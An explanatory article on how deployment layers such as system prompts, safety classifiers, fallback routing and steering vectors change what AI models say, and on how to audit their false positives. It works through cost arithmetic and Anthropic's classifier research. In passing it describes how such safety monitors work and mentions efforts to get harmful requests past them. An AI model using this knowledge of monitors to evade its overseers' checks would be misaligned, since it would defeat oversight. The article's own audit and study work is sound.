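# How deployment-time filters change what AI models say, and how to audit them

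## What stands between a trained model and its user

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model continues any text it receives. Few people use the weights directly. Companies add hidden instructions, programs that screen the request and the answer, and rules that send some requests to a different model. The answer a user sees depends on the weights and all of these additions.

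The *deployment stack* is the model's weights plus everything between them and the user that acts on a request or an answer. A *layer* is one component of that stack. The *bare model* is the weights run without added classifiers, product instructions or rerouting. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that modern AI systems rarely consist of a single model, so a benchmark score for the model gives a limited view of the system.

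People also reach the same model by different routes, or *access surfaces*: a chat website, a phone app, or a programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from request to answer into nine stages at which a chat website and an API can differ. These include hidden instructions, the assignment of accounts to model versions, the user's saved settings, tools such as web search, and any filtering of the finished text. An outside tester can hold some of these fixed and vary others, but cannot see some differences at all, including whether both routes lead to exactly the same weights.

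### One harmless request

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chat assistant which symptoms to watch for overnight in a patient who has eaten castor beans, which contain the poison ricin. The assistant is an application the hospital built on an AI company's model, which it pays to access through an API. The hospital is imaginary, but each step below has a counterpart in real products.

The application first puts a *system prompt* in front of the question. This is a set of instructions from a developer or operator that the user usually cannot see. The hospital's prompt might tell the model to address clinical staff, keep answers short and send questions about doses to the pharmacy. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of such prompts, says that they persist across all conversations and that companies rarely disclose them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a partial exception. Its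 *System prompts* pages give one version of the prompt behind its apps for each current model, but not the versions that apply when web search is on.

Components between the user and the model may also add text to the question, such as the ward's poisoning protocol or the nurse's earlier chats. Neumann and Singh, in *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), call these components "middle layers" and use an invented mental-health chatbot to show how their effects add up. A user writes that they feel overwhelmed. The memory function adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. That pattern activates a workplace counselling protocol, and a safety filter combines both signals with its own risk rules and escalates the case as possible burnout. Neumann and Singh allow that the escalation may be right, but a remark about a bad day can become a high-priority case without any component malfunctioning.

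The request next goes to an *input classifier*, a separate model that scores it and can block it before the main model writes anything. The hospital might run its own classifier, rely on the AI company's, or send the text to a *moderation API*, a service that returns harm scores for the product to act on. *Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (2025) cites OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as examples of external checks, and contrasts them with methods that look for signs of harm in the main model's internal states.

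Text other than the nurse's own message can also trigger a classifier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Fable 5 and 5.1 check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. The attached poisoning protocol could therefore trigger a block even if the question alone would not. The form of the text can matter as well as its subject. For an older model, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warned developers that encoded strings and overly long or complex system prompts could trigger filters meant for weapons, because they resemble attempts to disguise content.

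It is hard to predict from the published rules whether the nurse's question would pass Fable 5's biology classifier. The symptoms of ricin poisoning fit two categories that are handled differently. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists "understanding symptoms" among the everyday questions that should now get through far more often, but it also lists toxicology among the subjects that still go to a less capable model.

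If the request triggers no filter, the model writes its answer. It may still refuse, because training has made refusal the likely response to certain requests. An *output classifier*, a separate model that scores the answer, can then stop the text, sometimes after part of it has appeared on the screen. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial answer when this happens.

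A classifier only produces a score or a label. The product's code determines what happens next. By default, Claude's own apps rerun a flagged request on one of Anthropic's Opus models, show the user a notice, and stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The API doesn't switch models unless the developer has set that up. If the hospital's programmers haven't, their application receives a response with no text and the label "refusal", and the nurse sees whatever message the programmers wrote for that case.

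If they did set it up, a further rule applies, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute model without the original model running. This is reasonable because the flagged text is still in the conversation, so the original model's classifier would probably fire again. But one flagged question can then determine which model answers the next several, even if those are harmless.

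### Four ways to change an answer

Withholding the answer is the bluntest thing a layer can do. The nurse gets a blank or a stock apology. Anthropic's API adds a short code for the policy area, such as "bio" or "cyber", which the hospital's software may or may not pass on.

A product can instead pass a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model, which writes the answer. This is called *fallback*. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience for users than an outright refusal. That seems right for the nurse, since the signs of ricin poisoning are textbook knowledge, but a researcher with a harder question might lose more from the switch.

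A deployer can also change the instructions while keeping the same model. The hospital's rule about doses works this way. A nurse who asks how much activated charcoal to give gets the pharmacy's extension number, and the reply may not reveal that the same model would have stated a dose under a different prompt.

The least familiar method alters the model's computation at run time. A *steering vector* is a set of numbers that software adds to the model's intermediate results to push the output towards or away from some trait. A small fine-tuned add-on has a similar effect, using extra weights that software can attach for some requests and not others. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5's launch documents listed both techniques, along with modified prompts, as ways to make the model less effective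 at helping to build advanced AI. Users would have received no notice. Anthropic soon replaced this arrangement with refusals and fallbacks that users can see.

Add-ons of this kind blur the line between training and deployment a little, because someone has to train them. They still count as a layer here because the original weights don't change and an operator can choose for each request whether to use the extra weights.

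### Why a layer is not like training

A company can change its model's behavior with further training, but that is slow. Vadlamani and colleagues note that deployed systems need fixes too quickly for the whole model to be retrained each time an audit finds a fault. Layers are quicker to change, though some take longer than others. A developer can rewrite a system prompt within the hour because it is only text. Changing Fable 5's hidden safeguard took days. The model launched on June 9, 2026, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic announced the change late the following evening. In a statement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, the company promised visible fallbacks starting that week.

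Updating the biology classifier took even longer. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules separating permitted from restricted content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic describes no change to Fable 5 itself, and the model kept its name, but a July 2026 audit of how it handled biology questions would have been out of date for Anthropic's own apps by the second week of August.

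It might still have been current elsewhere. The new classifier reached those apps and Anthropic's developer platform on August 6, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. System prompts also differ by route, because updates to the prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to the API. Two people who ask a model of the same name the same question on the same day can therefore be subject to different classifiers or system prompts.

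The people who write the rules differ as well. Neumann and Singh distinguish the developers of the model, the integrators who configure it for a client, the specialists who supply guidelines for their field, and the users who set preferences. Each typically sees only their own part. In the hospital's case, the AI company wrote the biology policy, the hospital wrote the rule about doses, and a third firm may have set the threshold for a high score in its moderation service. Quite possibly, nobody has read all three together. *AISPA* warns that even a well-behaved model can act against its users if its system prompt prioritizes engagement over accuracy.

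Deployment-time filters don't change a model's weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 and a restricted product, Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Someone who inspected only the weights could not tell which product they came from.

To a user, a refusal that comes from training can look identical to one that comes from a layer between the model and the user. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic's API labels both "refusal" and that a separate category field shows which classifier fired. It advises developers to treat the refusal as generic when that field is empty. An auditor who counts refusals without recording the field has measured the model and its layers together, and cannot say which part was responsible.

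### Counting the errors

A *false positive* is a harmless request or answer that a layer treats as harmful. A *false negative* is a harmful one that it lets through. The counts below describe 10,000 requests to an imaginary classifier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

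The classifier produces 198 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it flags, is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 90 out of 288, or about 31%. Although a harmless user has a 1 in 50 chance of being blocked, more than two thirds of the people blocked have done nothing wrong.

Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same classifier would catch 9 of them and flag about 200 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to about 4%, while its false positive rate would still be 2%. A filter for rare harms will therefore tend to have low precision even when it is technically good.

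Companies often publish neither figure. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That number includes both correct and mistaken flags, and it counts whole sessions on any subject, so readers can't tell from it how often the safeguards stop a harmless biology question.

Whether a tool is judged fair can depend on how fairness is measured. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different standard because its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

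Every cell in the table also depends on someone's judgement of what is harmful. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. If toxicology is within scope, the developer may record a block on the nurse's question as a correct detection, although it is a false positive by the definition used here because the request was harmless. The table also weights every error equally, which few people would do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

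### The claim under test

Critics of deployment layers tend to conflate the claim that these layers distort a model's values with the claim that nobody examines the layers.

The distortion half concerns behaviour. *Value distortion* here means a systematic difference, caused by a layer, between how the system treats people or subjects and a stated standard for how it should. A single odd refusal does not count, nor does a difference that the bare model already shows. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, argues that they can introduce bias but can also let an operator adapt the system's definition of fairness to its setting. Auditors can test for value distortion by changing one layer while holding the rest fixed, or by sending pairs of requests that differ in a single feature.

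The other half concerns what auditors and companies do. Neumann and Singh contend that audits concentrate on either the underlying model or the finished application, and that researchers who do study the layers in between mostly take them one at a time. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* makes a similar criticism of safety testing. A record of who has tested which layer, and for what, would settle this. A layer can receive a great deal of one kind of testing and very little of another. Anthropic reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty searching for ways to get harmful requests past Fable 5's classifiers. This work looks for false negatives, so even complete success would not ensure that the nurse got an answer.

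## Deciding what counts as a distortion

When the hospital's assistant refuses the nurse's question about ricin, an auditor can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is a distortion. The auditor also needs a *baseline* to compare the system with, which reveals any difference, and a *standard* for how the system ought to treat the request, which determines whether that difference is good or bad. Auditors can easily use the baseline as the standard without noticing.

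### Four baselines

The bare model is the natural first baseline because comparing against it isolates the effect of the layers, but outsiders can rarely run this comparison on a commercial model. Even Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, is not quite bare. Anthropic lifted its cybersecurity safeguards for security partners and planned a separate version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

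When a deployed model's answers differ from the bare model's, a layer has changed them, but the change may be an improvement. In one of Anthropic's tests, models of this class predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter that blocks such work deliberately makes answers differ widely from the bare model's, and so does a system prompt that makes answers fairer or more accurate.

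The default API is what any paying developer gets without special permission. Using it as the baseline has a big advantage: other people can repeat the test. If the API answers a question that the hospital's assistant refuses, the hospital's own additions are the likely cause. But Fable 5's classifiers also run on the API, so a biology question may be blocked in both places, and the comparison would then show no difference, however heavy the filtering.

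Some companies also offer a looser version to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. In 2025 Anthropic described vetting such users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how good their information security was. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security professionals, while the company's ordinary models block most cybersecurity work. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives select institutions with service agreements more detailed answers on *dual-use* subjects, where the same knowledge can help or harm, but it still blocks anything associated with making weapons.

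If the verified version answers and the ordinary one refuses, the developer evidently considers the answer acceptable for some users, so the restriction depends on who is asking. Refusing an ordinary user can still be justified, since the company knows much less about that user. The difference between the two versions shows what unverified users lose, and a competent researcher without a qualifying institution loses all of it. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

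Another baseline is the developer's published policy, which is a text rather than a running system. If the product departs from the policy, it isn't doing what the company said it would, and the company will find that hard to dismiss. But this baseline doesn't test whether the rules are good, so a filter that perfectly enforces a bad rule will pass. Policies are also often too vague to settle a particular case, as with the nurse's question.

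Using several baselines narrows down the cause. If the verified version answers the nurse and both the default API and the hospital's assistant refuse, the AI company's general filter is the most likely cause. If only the hospital's assistant refuses, the auditor should read the hospital's system prompt first.

### Intended restrictions, misfires and side effects

A gap can have three quite different explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

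Sometimes the developer intends the restriction, as when Anthropic reroutes toxicology questions. People who object to it disagree with the policy, and a more accurate classifier would only enforce that policy more reliably.

A misfire is a block that the layer's own policy does not require. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Claude Opus refused to answer "what is a *k*-mer?" The term, which students learn early, means a run of *k* letters in a genetic sequence. The same week, the model freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. It is hard to imagine a biosecurity policy that would require both results. One researcher's experience can't establish how often such misfires happen, but better training data might fix them.

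Side effects are harder to catch because nobody wrote a rule about them. *Position is Power* describes a test in which researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that its audience was a Christian and asked it to describe a heterosexual person. The description changed depending on whether the information about the audience was in the system prompt or the user's message. An operator who adds such a line probably wants a suitable tone and has no view on how the model should describe heterosexual people. If each contributor sees only their own instructions, there may also be nobody who can foresee the combined result. A published policy is little help in judging these effects, so the auditor has to use a standard from outside it, such as discrimination law or the operator's own promise of equal treatment.

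Some blocks fit none of these descriptions neatly. Anthropic's explanation of its biology filter describes a *safety margin* of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway, out of caution. Anthropic set this margin deliberately but also calls the blocks inside it false positives, which is fair because nearly all of them affect harmless users. Auditors do best to count these blocks separately, because reporting them as malfunctions invites the reply that the filter works as designed, and leaving them out would hide a real burden on users.

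### How sure a filter should be before it blocks

Whether a margin is reasonable depends partly on arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, because it is a mistake only if the request was harmless. Allowing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

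p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should block any request whose chance of being harmful is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That includes a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same reasoning to a bank that declines a large credit card payment although the payment is probably legitimate.

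A ratio of 1,000 to 1 has drastic consequences when harmful requests are fairly common. The imaginary classifier described earlier caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. The table adds up the errors under three policies over 10,000 requests, counting each wrongful block as 1 and each miss as 1,000.

| Policy | 100 of the requests are harmful | 10 of the requests are harmful |
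|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Use the classifier | 10,198 | about 1,200 |
| Block everything | 9,900 | 9,990 |

When one request in a hundred is harmful, blocking the whole subject does slightly less damage overall than using a decent classifier at its present setting. When one in a thousand is harmful, blocking the subject does eight times as much damage as the classifier. So a company that blocks nearly everything on a subject is relying on guesses about both how common misuse is and how bad it would be.

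The threshold applies to true probabilities, which are not the same as a classifier's scores. Developers often train classifiers on sets with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. Elkan derives a correction that assumes only the proportions differ, and that harmful and harmless requests are each alike in training and in use. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and used where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a true probability of 0.1% corresponds to a score of about 91%. A filter that blocks at a score of 90% therefore follows the 1,000-to-1 rule almost exactly, though an auditor who learns only that it "blocks at 90%" might think it lenient.

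Fallback makes a wrongful block less harmful. Suppose a harmless user loses only a tenth as much from getting a slightly weaker model's answer as from being refused. The threshold then falls from about 0.1% to about 0.01%. Requests between those two figures, which the filter should have allowed when the only alternative was a refusal, are now worth rerouting. A product with fallback can therefore have a higher false positive rate than one that refuses and still do its users less harm in total, so comparing the two rates directly would be unfair.

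With fallback, a correct detection no longer prevents all the harm, because the harmful user still gets an answer from the weaker substitute model. C_miss in the formula therefore has to shrink by the harm the substitute still makes possible. This hardly matters if the substitute is nearly useless to an attacker, but if it gives 95% of the help the original model would, the threshold rises to about 0.2%, higher than it was without fallback. The argument for fallback depends on a substitute that is good enough for harmless users and much less useful to dangerous ones. That is hardest to achieve for professional virologists, whose harmless work may need the same abilities an attacker would want.

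Designers don't always reason this way. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined filters that keep planted false documents away from models that search a document collection. None of the published filters it surveyed set its threshold according to the harm at stake. Most used fixed settings or cut-offs taken from scores on clean documents, and 12 of 21 published evaluations gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use. These filters have a different job from a biology classifier, but the same omission is worth looking for in any filter. Kumar and Sahaym also built a rule based on the harm at stake, and it changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions. When a filter's scores bunch near 0 and 1, moving the threshold makes little difference, and weighing harms will not fix a filter that gives harmless requests very high scores.

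### The argument over a safety margin

The case for a deliberately broad filter starts with a possible harm that is large and hard to recognise in a request. Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen. Someone planning a weapon can present the work as research of this kind. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the company's account of five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These cases are some evidence that the worry is more than theoretical, but they are far from proof that anyone was building a weapon. Gounder also stresses that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily, without legal safeguards to back it up, which suggests that a more permissive developer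 would have faced no further check.

Critics reply that the company is judging its own case, because the developer estimates C_miss and outsiders mostly cannot check the estimate. In cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that readers can't see the input data, test settings, model answers or grading for the evaluations behind Fable 5's biology restrictions, but admits that the evaluations could be fine. Still, multiplying C_miss by ten cuts the threshold to about a tenth, so an unchecked estimate can justify almost any filter.

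Defenders of caution reasonably answer that waiting for good estimates is also risky. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument about an earlier model in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company could not rule out that the model was dangerous, though it did not claim to know that it was, and could relax the protections if further tests allowed. A developer also loses business when it turns paying customers away, so it has some reason not to exaggerate the danger. And publishing detailed tests of weapons-related skills could itself be hazardous.

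Even without seeing the tests, an auditor can partly assess a filter by using the formula in reverse to find the ratio of harms that would justify it. If a filter blocks a class of requests of which perhaps one in a million is harmful, the block makes sense only if a miss is about a million times as bad as a wrongful block. The developer can then defend that ratio or narrow the filter. The one-in-a-million figure is hard to establish, but the auditor and the developer would at least be arguing about the same number.

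The other main argument for a broad filter, made by Anthropic, is that it avoids delaying the model for customers outside biology while the company builds a more precise classifier. Biologists lost little from Fable 5's early launch compared with a later one, since they would have been using an older model either way. They see a loss because they compare themselves with other customers, who now have a better model.

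The harm of a wrongful block can be measured against not releasing the model or against using a narrower filter. Either baseline is legitimate, but mixing them is a mistake. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known set of loan data, whose cost table counted refusing a good customer as a loss and refusing a bad one as free. The two entries should have been equal, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied. With a filter, the mistake would be to measure the harm against no release, which makes it look nearly zero, and then use that estimate to choose between a broad filter and a narrow one. The early-release argument supports launching with a broad filter when the alternative is not launching, but it doesn't support keeping that filter once a narrower one is ready.

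People who had no part in the decision bear much of the burden in the meantime. The toxicologist whose work stalls did not choose the ratio, and she gains from a quick release mainly if she also uses the model for something else. The victims of an attack would have no say either, and would lose far more. This is a strong reason to have a filter but a weaker reason to keep widening it, because each step blocks more harmless people and catches fewer dangerous requests than the step before. Verification can ease some of the burden, but only for people the developer is prepared to verify.

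The record on how long a margin lasts is mixed. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% within two months of launch. With Fable 5.1, it reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because it now allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities. It has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists. But Anthropic said in August 2026 that researchers in biology and chemistry would stay limited to its Opus models for the time being, and in September the newer Opus 5.5 arrived with stronger safeguards. According to bede.im, Opus 5 had answered a question about a technique for preparing patient samples, but Opus 5.5 refused it, with a notice attributing the stricter safeguards to the model's greater capability. Individual margins do shrink, but new ones appear with new models, so a specialist who always wants the best model available may spend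 most of the time inside one.

### Why an average cannot show fairness

The threshold rule adds up the harm from errors without regard to who suffers it, and so does an average error rate. Suppose that 300 of the 9,900 harmless requests in the earlier example came from toxicologists, and that the classifier stopped 150 of them. Toxicologists then face a false positive rate of 50%, and everyone else faces one of 0.5%. The average is still 2%, the same as if the errors were spread evenly, so an auditor who sees only the average won't know to ask whether the difference is fair. The difference isn't necessarily unfair, since the developer may have meant to restrict toxicology and may have good reasons.

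Breaking down false positives by group helps, but it can mislead an auditor who ignores misses, because a filter that fails to protect a group can look lenient towards it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available moderation systems on hate speech in eleven languages. One small model wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless test cases in Hindi written in Latin letters, against 40% to 50% in each of the other languages. By that measure alone, it treated Hindi speakers best. But it flagged less in Hindi because it recognised less. It missed 72% of the Hindi cases of implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs or open insults, compared with 15% in English.

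Equal error rates would not guarantee equal burdens either. A wrongful block harms a night nurse with a sick patient more than it harms someone settling a bet. Some differences in measured error rates between groups are also only noise. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per group, the measured rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 9 percentage points on average. With 400 cases per group, the expected gap was still 4.6 points.

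## Measuring how often classifiers stop harmless requests

Most of the error rates in the examples so far were invented. Real ones are scarce because only the company that runs a classifier can see everything it blocks. Anthropic has described its classifiers in two detailed papers, published a year apart, which report refusal figures of 0.38% and then 0.05%. Whether these figures are as small as they look for the people who get blocked depends on how the classifiers work and what the percentages count.

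### Teaching a classifier what is harmless

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a *constitution*, a written list of restricted and permitted content. The one for chemical weapons restricts acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits the chemistry of cooking, common medicines and laboratory safety. It also lists planning a school shooting and making a fake ID as "harmless", because this classifier covers only chemical weapons and other safeguards have to handle the rest. A request labelled "harmless" in a classifier's training data may therefore only be outside that classifier's scope.

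A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords them for variety. Sharma and colleagues also add harmless requests collected from contractors rather than from real conversations. The classifier therefore learns what harmless users ask largely from guesses, and it will probably do worst on subjects nobody thought to write about.

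Sharma and colleagues set a limit on false positives and then catch as much harmful material as they can within that limit. Under that procedure, adding the examples generated from the permitted list improved detection by more than 40%. A developer could presumably use the same gain to reduce wrongful blocks instead. In early experiments, the researchers reduced false positives directly by finding harmless subjects that one version blocked too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

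Surprisingly, classifiers built from a model already trained to refuse did worse than classifiers built from a model without that training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the earlier training interferes, since the model may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution counts only some of it as harmful.

The 2025 system pairs an input classifier with an output classifier. The output classifier rescores the answer after every *token*, a word or piece of a word, and stops the text as soon as the score passes a threshold. A long harmless answer is scored more times than a short one, so it has more chances of being stopped by mistake.

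The input classifier blocks some harmless text because its task description requires it to. It must flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, and any completely unintelligible conversation. A hobbyist explaining an invented language to Claude falls under this rule, which is deliberately broad to leave a safety margin.

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, a rate they call impractical. After they lengthened the permitted list, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more, an improved version covering the same broad range of weapons refused about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure is for another version, which covered only chemical weapons and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

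### Checking the whole exchange at lower cost

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the request. The change was mainly meant to catch more attacks, but context can also show that a text is harmless. For example, a paragraph about a poison's effects looks less suspicious after a question about monitoring a patient. Refusals on live traffic were about half those of the older design, but the new one used 50% more computation because a larger model had to process every answer.

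The next change was a *cascade*, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic, to a larger, more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the answer, so that stage can be overly sensitive without annoying users. Refusals barely changed, and the computing required fell to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's, partly because the researchers had also moved to newer models and tuned the software.

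The final version uses a *linear probe* as the first stage. While the main model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it, and their training method heavily penalised confident false alarms. The probe alone still flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did. The finished system therefore passes about 5.5% of traffic from the probe to a larger classifier and uses a weighted average of their two scores to make the final decision.

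| System | Compute cost, older design = 100 | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last step cut the system's compute to about an eighth, but the resulting version, which Anthropic describes as production-grade, had a refusal rate nearly 40% higher than the cascade's. Some of that difference may come from the traffic, since the systems were deployed at different times and did not all guard the same Claude model.

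### What 0.38% and 0.05% count

Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The total refusal rate also includes any refusals by the model itself.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, adds that the increase was not statistically significant. This does not show that the classifiers had no effect. If Claude alone refused about 1% of conversations, two separate samples of 5,000 could differ by 0.4 percentage points by chance, so a test of this size can't rule out chance as the cause of a 0.38-point increase. But if the researchers used the same answers in both conditions, adding classifiers could only add refusals, so the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The only uncertainty would then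 be how common such refusals are in general, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system would have refused in a *shadow deployment* in December 2025, when it scored live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post announcing the system, calls this an 87% drop from the original. The arithmetic is right, but the older figure is an increase per conversation for chemical weapons only, while the newer one is a rate per query for classifiers that cover more than chemical weapons. Because a conversation can contain many queries, the change of unit alone makes the newer figure look better. The broader coverage has the opposite effect.

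The table has a fairer comparison. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the newer design's 0.050% is a drop of about a third. The saving in computation is far more impressive than the reduction in refusals.

### Why a refusal rate is not a false positive rate

Anthropic's announcement also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of queries refused, which includes any harmful ones that the system correctly stopped. If h is the share of queries that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate, then

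refusal rate = h × r + (1 − h) × f.

One published number is not enough to work out three unknowns. For example, if a classifier flags 500 of a million exchanges (0.05%), and only 10 of the million are harmful, then at least 490 of the flags are on harmless exchanges. Precision is 2% if the classifier catches all 10, and lower if it misses any. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of harm, also assuming that the classifier misses nothing.

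| Harmful exchanges per million | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 0.2% | 0.050% |
| 10 | 490 | 2% | 0.049% |
| 100 | 400 | 20% | 0.040% |
| 250 | 250 | 50% | 0.025% |

When harm is rare, the refusal rate is close to the false positive rate and is a good upper bound on it, so Anthropic's loose wording barely distorts the average. But precision varies 250-fold across the table while the refusal rate stays fixed at 0.05%, so nobody can tell from that rate whether a flagged user is probably dangerous or almost certainly innocent. This matters a great deal if the company also uses flags to warn or suspend accounts.

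The figure of 10 per million is an assumption. As a rough guide to real rates, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 86 per million conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would break the company's harassment policy. Serious requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer than harassment, although one persistent attacker can send hundreds.

A filter with a precision of 2% can still be worth using. By the rule described earlier, blocking 490 harmless exchanges to stop 10 harmful ones is worthwhile if missing a harmful exchange is more than 49 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The low precision is still a reason not to treat everyone who gets blocked as a suspect.

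### Long sessions and unlucky users

People usually send more than one request. If each exchange has the same chance f of being wrongly blocked, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in n exchanges is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Over 20 exchanges, a rate of 0.05% gives about 1.0%, and a rate of 0.38% gives about 7.3%. The second result is only an illustration, because 0.38% is already a rate per conversation. Similarly, Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, can't be compared directly with a rate per query.

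Wrongful blocks matter more for software agents. If each call had a 0.05% chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent that called the model 1,000 times during a long coding job would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block. Depending on how its developer has handled refusals, the agent might briefly switch to another model or stop halfway through the job.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. Classifiers take in earlier parts of the conversation, so text that triggered one may well trigger it again. This clustering means that wrongful blocks affect fewer sessions but disrupt each of them more. In the extreme case, a session is blocked either at every exchange or at none. An average block rate of 0.05% would then affect only 0.05% of 20-exchange sessions, but those sessions would be useless. The true share of sessions affected is probably between 0.05% and the 1.0% expected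 if errors were independent.

A company can also deliberately make errors correlated. OpenAI's Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. This is a sensible response to someone who keeps probing the limits, but it may also make the model more likely to refuse a harmless security researcher whose early questions looked suspicious. An estimate that assumes errors are independent leaves this out.

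Errors can cluster by person as well as by session. Suppose that 1% of users send 1% of all exchanges and suffer every wrongful block. If the overall rate of wrongful blocks is 0.05%, the rate for these users is 5%. Over a 20-exchange session, each of them would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming errors within the group are independent. The other 99% of users would never be wrongly blocked and could truthfully report that the filter causes them no trouble.

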